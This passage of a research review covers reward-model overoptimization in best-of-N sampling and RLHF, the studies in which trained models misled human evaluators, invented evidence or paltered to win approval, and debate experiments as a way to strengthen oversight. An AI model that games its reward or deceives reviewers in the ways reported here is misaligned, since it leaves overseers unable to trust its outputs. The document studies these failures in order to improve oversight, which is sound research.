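with natural logarithms. This is exact if no two answers tie, and an upper bound if they can. A model that always writes the same answer, for example, isn't changed by selection at all.

| N | KL divergence | Average position of the top hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

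Going from 100 answers to 60,000 takes 600 times as much computing but less than triples the divergence.

### The first overoptimization curves

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reported an early case of decline. The researchers introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, and trained a scorer to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For the training data, a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was faulty.

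When the scorer chose among 100 solutions, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. Accuracy kept improving up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches eventually find wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. They also found that a small scorer worked well with a large model, and suspect that the scorer often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

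Collecting human ratings for every size of search would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with each small model and used the gold model to score the answers it ranked highest.

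The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where zero is the average score of an unselected answer. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and then used it to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000.

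The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline can therefore be very slow as N grows. If the peak came at 400 answers, where the divergence is about 5, the top-scoring answer would be no better than an unselected one at a divergence of 20, which corresponds to about 1.3 billion answers, far more than the experiment tested.

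Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the model that writes the answers had less effect on overoptimization. With 6 billion parameters, this model gained less from the search than with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both sizes.

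Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors true quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

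### Returns on more human ratings

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion, and their searches covered up to 8,192 answers. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded how high the gold score got before it levelled off or fell.

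This best gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues also derive that pattern from an idealized model in which the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

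The ceiling would be $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ with unlimited comparisons, which grows like the best of N normal candidates, but with limited comparisons it stops rising once $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Searching further can't produce a better answer on average, because the comparisons don't contain the information needed to recognize one.

For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fit the data almost equally well. Either way, the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4, so collecting more ratings only slowly makes a larger search worthwhile.

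### Why a longer search can do harm

Imagine a reward model that ranks answers perfectly except for the 1% to which it gives the highest scores, which are worthless. Every other answer has a true quality equal to its position $u$. The average true quality of the top hit is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\times 0.99^{\,N+1}$$

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.81 for the best of 10, 0.36 for the best of 100 and almost zero for the best of 1,000. Yet the reward model ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test.

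*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so anyone who finds a peak knows there isn't a higher one at a larger N. The paper describes the decline as a winner's curse, like that of a bidder who wins an auction by overestimating what the item is worth. It calls the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the theorem allows for steady improvement, so it doesn't show that every search eventually does harm.

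The theorem doesn't specify where the peak is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) relates the peak's location to two quantities, one of which is the reward model's mean squared error on random answers, $\varepsilon^2$. Because best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, the mean squared error on top hits can be up to $N\varepsilon^2$. In the imaginary example, the mean squared error is about 0.01 for random answers and 0.63 for the best of 100.

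The other quantity is *coverage*, which describes how readily the original model produces good answers. If one answer in 50 is good, the coverage coefficient $C$ is 50, and it takes about 150 answers to have a 95% chance of getting at least one good one. A higher coefficient means that good answers are rarer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring quality on a scale from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N falls short of the good answers by at most about

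$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

Simply increasing N fails because the first term shrinks as the search gets more chances to find a good answer, but the second grows as it gets more chances to find an error. The best compromise is an N of around $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, but users rarely know $C$ or $\varepsilon$, and both vary from prompt to prompt.

Even with the best N, the guaranteed shortfall is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, whereas the best possible method could achieve about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. If $C\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.1 and 0.03. When answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method.

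### A more favourable verdict

Adam Block, who worked on that paper, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). This later paper measures success by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the same model. It measures the reward model's error by the share of random pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. By these standards, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor.

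There are good reasons for changing the measures. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer scores highest. People also usually say only which of two answers is better, so any numerical scale of true quality is partly invented.

The two papers' results are mathematically compatible. Average quality can depend heavily on a few extremely good or bad answers, while a win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss like any other. Win rate seems a reasonable measure for a chatbot that writes poems. The average is more informative for medical advice, where one dangerous answer may matter more than many slightly better ones.

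In both papers, too large a search does harm. In Sriraman and Block's analysis, the reward model's errors lower the win rate by at most about N times the share of pairs it misorders, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For the reward model that misorders 2% of pairs, this bound is 0.2 for the best of 10 and 2 for the best of 100. A bound of 2 guarantees nothing, because a win rate can't fall by more than 1.

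### Changing how the search selects

The simplest remedy is to cap N. Khalaf and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best cap from a sample of answers that have both a reward score and a true score. The procedure estimates how true quality varies with $u$, then finds the N at which drawing one more answer would bring no gain, which is 9 or 10 in the imaginary example. But someone has to supply the true scores, including enough for answers near the very top of the range, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

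Softer selection methods don't always take the highest-scoring answer. Sriraman and Block propose drawing many answers and picking one at random from the best-scoring fraction, such as the top tenth. In the imaginary example, this gives an average quality of about 0.85 no matter how many answers the model writes, because only a tenth of the answers in that fraction are worthless. *Soft best-of-N*, which Khalaf and colleagues study, picks each answer with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. Depending on the setting, the choice ranges from nearly random to nearly identical to ordinary best-of-N.

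Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after altering the scores so that the reward model was wrong about the top 5%. With the best setting, the true score was about 10% higher than under best-of-N once the search reached about 50 answers. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, and in some of those runs the reward model was so misleading that choosing an answer at random worked best.

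Cobbe and colleagues had already tried something similar by choosing the final answer through a vote among the top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. It presumably helps because wrong solutions with high scores often reach different answers from each other.

Huang and colleagues' method discards every answer that scores below a threshold and picks among the rest with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds it. A separate setting controls how strict the selection is, so drawing more answers doesn't make it stricter. They prove that the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible average quality if the user chooses this setting well.

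In their experiments, the choice of reward model usually mattered more than the method of selection. With OASST, the smallest of four reward models, the best of 8,192 answers from a small language model was 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K than an unselected answer. With the largest reward model, it was 13.1% more accurate. The softer method gave gains of 0.9% and 12.4% with the same two reward models. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the softer method, because the researchers tuned its setting but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-N mostly did better when N was tuned too.

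### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Softer selection reduces the influence of all high reward scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify which high scores are likely to be unreliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The prediction tends to be poor for answers unlike those in the training data, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score and picks the answer with the highest result.

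Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K problems. They tested it on GSM8K, on the competition problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the answers, OASST scored them, and an answer key determined which were right. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
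|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline. On the other two sets, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward score worked better than the combination. That may be due more to OASST than to the penalty, since a good reward model should improve on familiarity alone. The comparison could easily come out differently with another reward model.

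The penalty assumes that unfamiliar answers are the ones the reward model misjudges. But an answer can be unfamiliar because it is unusually good, so a search for a new idea might discard the idea it was meant to find. A wrong answer that looks like an ordinary right one would receive almost no penalty. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it discourages all unusual answers equally, including the better ones.

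### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. The search can use the models' average score for each answer or their lowest. The lowest score protects against mistakes that only some of the models make, but not against mistakes they all make.

Training each model in an ensemble from a different starting point can make some errors differ, but models trained on the same ratings may well share others. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles, by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A plausible reason is that the models share errors, as the AI judges did in Iyengar's study.

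### Where a human checker would come in

These curves show how often the top hit is right, or how good it is, according to an answer key or a gold model. For a person who checks top hits, this is information about the base rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's top hit was right 17.3% of the time at the best N and 1.7% at N = 512. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones at both sizes. An accepted answer would be about 80% likely to be right at the best N and 25% at N = 512, even though the checker is no easier to mislead.

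The experiments don't measure how the checker's false-accept rate changes with N. Some answers that a reward model overrates might look absurd to a person, such as one that continues for pages after answering the question. In that case, the false-accept rate could fall as N grows, and a human check would be most useful where the reward model is weakest. But reward models learn from people's choices, so they may learn to reward whatever misleads people. A larger search would then find answers that are wrong in ways people tend to miss.

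Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They distinguish a reward model's errors in predicting ratings from errors in the ratings themselves, which can arise when people choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The ratings in their experiment can't be wrong, because the gold model's score is correct by definition. If a fallible person replaced the gold model, the ratings might keep rising after true quality had begun to fall.

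An answer key avoids that problem but doesn't show whether a reader would have been convinced. To measure that, researchers would need to have people judge wrong top hits at several values of N, and have the same people judge randomly drawn wrong answers for comparison.

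## Experiments with people judging answers optimized to win approval

Reward models learn from people's choices, so they can also learn people's mistakes. If hurried raters tend to prefer confident answers that include a statistic, a search using a reward model trained on their choices will select such answers, whether or not they are right. Anyone who reads the top result in a hurry will probably approve of it for the same reason.

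The normal model used earlier can show how much of the error a human check removes. Split the scorer's error into two parts:

$$S = T + H + M$$

Here $T$ is true quality, $H$ is the error people make when they rate an answer, and $M$ is the reward model's error in predicting their ratings. Suppose the three are independent and each has a variance of one. The best score among 1,000 answers then averages $\sqrt{3} \times 3.24 = 5.61$, and each part contributes 1.87. A person who checks the top-scoring answer repeats the error $H$ but not $M$, so they rate it at 3.74 on average, twice its true quality. A second reader with the same habits would also give it 3.74. Real readers differ, so they repeat only the part of $H$ that they share with the raters.

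Most experiments on this problem use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead of best-of-N sampling. RLHF repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The selection happens during training, so even a single answer from the trained model is something like the best result of a search.

### A test with readers and programmers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers that a language model wrote before and after this kind of training. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but most people would need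 about 15 minutes to read the whole passage.

In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult programming problem from the APPS dataset. They could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts,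 which was higher than the correlation between actual correctness and the verdicts (0.49) and almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63).

Training made people approve of more answers but barely changed how many were correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
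| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers accepted cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. Even if evaluators had approved every correct program, their approval would have had a likelihood ratio of only 3.4 before training and 2.1 afterwards. In the first row, evaluators judging the trained model did worse than chance.

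Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments were often self-contradictory.

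As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not the training method, caused the problem.

### A replication that failed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a tenth of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward models were never given the passage, so training had almost no way to favor a correct argument over one that only sounded correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered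 with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on the programmers.

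Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. This defence has some force, since nobody can read 3,700 words carefully in three minutes, but even a hurried rater can look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model couldn't do.

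The human judges did accept more wrong answers, which shows that selecting for arguments that convince a reward model can also produce arguments that convince people, at least when the scorer can hardly tell right from wrong. Given the replication, however, this result is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same when the scorer has the relevant information.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Suppose people accept 90% of right answers both before and after training, and the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the chance that an approved answer is right would still rise from 65% to 77%. But approval would add only 5 percentage points to the chance that an answer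 is right after training, compared with 16 before training.

Both experiments used small models that are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the human test with a current model. Conversations with AI can shift people's political opinions, but that is a different task from getting a wrong answer past someone looking for mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate a false-accept rate.

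### Judging before and after the outcome

Other studies have compared people's first impressions with what they thought once they knew more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using a larger language model as the customer. One version learned from ratings the simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings it gave after finding out how the purchase turned out.

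Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
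|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable, so people who used the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited, though the correlation was clear for the second chatbot.

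These users couldn't check what the chatbot told them, so their first rating was hardly a check. Their second rating used a fact that the chatbot couldn't influence. The experiment therefore shows the value of outside information more clearly than it shows how a careful reader would perform.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping test, all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked also became more common, including unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. The increases on political questions were smaller, about 4% to 10%.

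The best evidence on experts comes from research proposals. In an earlier study, specialists in language processing rated AI-written ideas higher than ideas from human researchers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system started with 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, so the specialists were judging its top-ranked ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each project took about 100 hours, and new reviewers judged the results without knowing whether the idea came from a human or an AI.

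| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, judged from the proposal | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Effectiveness, judged from the results | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall quality, judged from the proposal | 5.38 | 4.60 |
| Overall quality, judged from the results | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure that both reviews used. The AI ideas ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects the final difference was not statistically significant.

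Errors peculiar to the AI system's ranking can't easily explain the fall, because the specialists had already judged the ideas afresh. Si and colleagues also assigned ideas at random within each topic, rather than picking those with the best reviews, which would have made some disappointment inevitable. So the specialists seem to have systematically overrated the AI ideas. Their comments suggest this was partly because they often assumed the experiments would work.

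Selection may have contributed by favouring ideas that sound exciting on paper. But the study included no random sample of the 4,000 AI ideas, so it can't separate the effect of the search from a general tendency to overrate what the model writes. Some researchers also replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic ones, which weakened six of the AI projects, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

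### Whether checking stays easier than producing

People usually delegate work on the assumption that checking it is easier than doing it. Commenters on Jan Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment* discussed at length whether this still holds when a search has selected the work to convince the checker. Leike proposed building an AI system just capable enough to help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would then have to judge the system's proposals.

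One commenter objected that searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also favours proposals that fool the reviewer. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a given reviewer would accept as a good proposal, only a tiny fraction would actually be good, on this argument, because being good is a demanding extra condition.

Another commenter supposed that $2^{200}$ proposals look promising and $2^{100}$ are correct. A random choice among the promising ones would then be correct with probability $2^{-100}$, and selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising wouldn't help.

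The main reply was that the same calculation applies to human authors. Almost all the convincing documents a person could write are also wrong, yet people do sometimes write good proposals and recognize them. According to this reply, fooling a reviewer is admittedly easier when the evaluation is short, but with a long evaluation and informed critics looking for flaws, doing good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass.

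Counting the right and wrong documents that would convince a reviewer doesn't show how likely a convincing one is to be right, because no author picks evenly among them. Suppose a model writes convincing right proposals with probability $g$ and convincing wrong ones with probability $w$. If a search stops at the first proposal that convinces the reviewer, the odds that it is right are $g/w$. If the search continues and returns the *most* convincing proposal, the odds depend on whether right or wrong proposals are more common among the most convincing ones, as in Yano and colleagues' analysis of scores.

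The critics' better point is that human and AI authors may have very different values of $g/w$. A human author knows how they arrived at a proposal and usually wants it to work, so their mistakes are mostly honest and aren't selected for being hard to see. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval can select for mistakes that reviewers miss. One commenter suggested training the system to imitate existing research instead, which should keep $g/w$ closer to the human level.

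Longer evaluation would help, but the two sides disagree about how much. The commenter who gave the illustrative figures guessed that $2^{300}$ proposals might convince a reviewer during training, $2^{250}$ after a day's thought and $2^{150}$ after five years. That would still leave about a quadrillion convincing proposals for every correct one. But the conclusion depends entirely on these exponents, which are invented. If five years of scrutiny left only $2^{101}$ convincing proposals, half of them would be correct.

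Leike doubted that reviewers working alone could avoid accepting bad proposals, but was fairly optimistic about reviewers with help from AI. On this view, rejecting many good proposals matters less because a computer can always write more. That is true only if reviewers very rarely accept wrong proposals, since every extra proposal is another chance to accept a wrong one. Suppose 1% of proposals are right and a reviewer accepts 1% of the wrong ones. About 48% of accepted proposals are right if the reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones, but only about 9% are if the reviewer accepts 10% of them.

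The problem would be worst for a system that considered every possible plan and carried out the one with the highest grade. Some plans would get an enormous grade by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and a complete search would find them. Some alignment researchers conclude that designers should avoid such systems instead of trying to perfect the grader. Others think search is too useful to give up. They point out that people who award grants already receive proposals written to please them, and try to make their reviews harder to fool. Best-of-N sampling is far from the extreme case, because picking the best of 1,000 answers makes any particular answer at most 1,000 times as likely to be the output.

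Both sides accept that the answer varies between fields. A flawed argument in mathematics is usually easier to expose than one in philosophy. Cryptography is a disputed case. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognize a good cipher, and nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. The reply was that recognizing a good cipher is still easier than inventing one, even if people often make mistakes. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, and using the results to help with the rest.

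### Measurements that could decide it

Let $p_N$ be the share of top hits that are right in a search of $N$ proposals. Let $h(N,t)$ and $a(N,t)$ be the shares of right and wrong top hits that reviewers accept after spending time $t$ on each. The odds that an accepted top hit is right are

$$\frac{p_N}{1-p_N}\times\frac{h(N,t)}{a(N,t)}$$

The optimists' case holds only if $a$ falls quickly as $t$ increases, even for large $N$, while $h$ stays high. The critics expect $a$ to stay close to $h$ for any amount of time reviewers can realistically spend, so that acceptance adds little to what was already known about $p_N$.

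Existing experiments don't cover enough of this range. Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and compared only two points, before and after training. Si and colleagues found a large change after researchers spent 100 hours per idea running experiments, so the study can't show whether 100 hours of reading and criticism would have exposed the same weaknesses.

A direct test would use problems with known answers and vary both the size of the search and the length of the review. For example, reviewers could spend three minutes, an hour or a day judging the top hits from searches of 1, 100 and 10,000 answers. This test would be expensive but not difficult to design. Applying the results to alignment research would be harder, because there is no answer key for the proposals that matter most, and a false-accept rate measured on programs or reading questions may not apply to them.

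## Debate experiments: does an opponent make the human check stronger?

Leike's optimism about reviewers depended on their having help from AI. One well-studied form of help is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems receive the same question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the original proposal both may defend the same answer, but most experiments assign them opposite ones.

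Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can assess both points without having thought of them.

In a debate, an equally capable opponent looks for the flaws that a reader would miss in the result of a large search, and the judge only has to recognize one when it is pointed out. Suppose a checker working alone accepts 90% of right top hits and 60% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. With an opponent, the checker reverses 80% of the mistaken acceptances but also 10% of the correct ones. The rates fall to 12% and 81%, and the likelihood ratio rises to 6.75. In general, if the opponent overturns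 a share $r$ of mistaken acceptances and a share $s$ of correct ones, it multiplies the likelihood ratio by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

Debate therefore strengthens an acceptance only if $r$ is larger than $s$. Irving and colleagues assume something similar when they claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where this holds.

Their own first experiment used images instead of language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing them, it favoured the honest one 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name its wrong digit in advance, because it could then adapt its lie during the game.

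In theory, debate can settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below $10^{24}$ and gives a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the total but the total is wrong, at least one count is also wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then splits that half in the same way, and after about 80 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

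### Two debaters or one adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people argue about the QuALITY stories that Wen and colleagues later used. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Judges couldn't read the story and relied on the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, a judge questioned a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

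Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and adviser. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a scorer that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Both studies used human judges for the results below.

| Study | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
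|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 88% | 78% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% for judges who saw a debate. Much of that improvement could come from the debaters' quotations from the story, which gave judges information they had lacked. The single adviser could also quote the story, so the 10-point difference between debate and one adviser is better evidence of what the opponent added.

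In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal key evidence that an opponent could have quoted. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round.

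Debate brought no improvement with GPT-4 in the 2023 study, probably because GPT-4 argued poorly. It often repeated quotations and seldom responded to its opponent's points. When it acted as the adviser, it also defended wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges rejected them 87% of the time, which left little for an opponent to expose.

Changes in who took part could explain some of the difference between 84% and 74% in the human study. Michael and colleagues introduced the single adviser several months into the study, and the group of debaters changed over time. The difference was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

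### Making both sides more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard they searched for persuasive arguments, with language models as the judges. With a single adviser, more persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate, because the search helped wrong answers more than right ones. In debates, the judge became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, because the search helped the debater with the right answer more. That debater could quote passages that the other had to explain away.

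This is the most direct evidence that an opponent can make a search for persuasive arguments helpful instead of harmful. But the searches were small, and going from 16 to 32 versions did not make the arguments any more persuasive. The result also depended on the marked quotations. Judges were less accurate without them, and Khan and colleagues expect that a debater with the wrong answer could then invent a different story.

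When a model judged each debate several times and took the majority verdict, it made 19% fewer errors, but with a single adviser, voting made it slightly less accurate. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it can't help if a misleading adviser fools the judge in the same way each time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including ones on mathematics, logic and science. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned an answer to defend, on every type of task. But picking the most persuasive of four arguments made little difference to the judges' accuracy, so Khan and colleagues' result may not hold outside reading tasks.

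### When the judge can see the evidence

A randomly assigned adviser is wrong half the time, so it is an easy standard to beat. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared debate with a judge working alone. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped most of the judges, though letting the judge read the article worked even better. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped the two mid-level judges little or not at all and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

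The experiments also included cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to checking a top hit, because the adviser has already selected the answer. The judge was about equally likely to agree whether that answer was right or wrong, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave almost no evidence that the answer was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

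Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the judgment is for. On the reading tasks, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would be 88% accurate. If a judge who also hears an opponent accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, overall accuracy falls to about 85%, but 93% of the accepted answers are right. Measured only by overall accuracy, this would look like a failure, even though the judge's acceptance has become better evidence that an answer is right.

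This may help explain the null results in *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging answers with help from a strong model. None of the methods tested beat consulting the model and letting it argue for whichever answer it chose. The paper's authors knew of no published test in which any method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a modern model.

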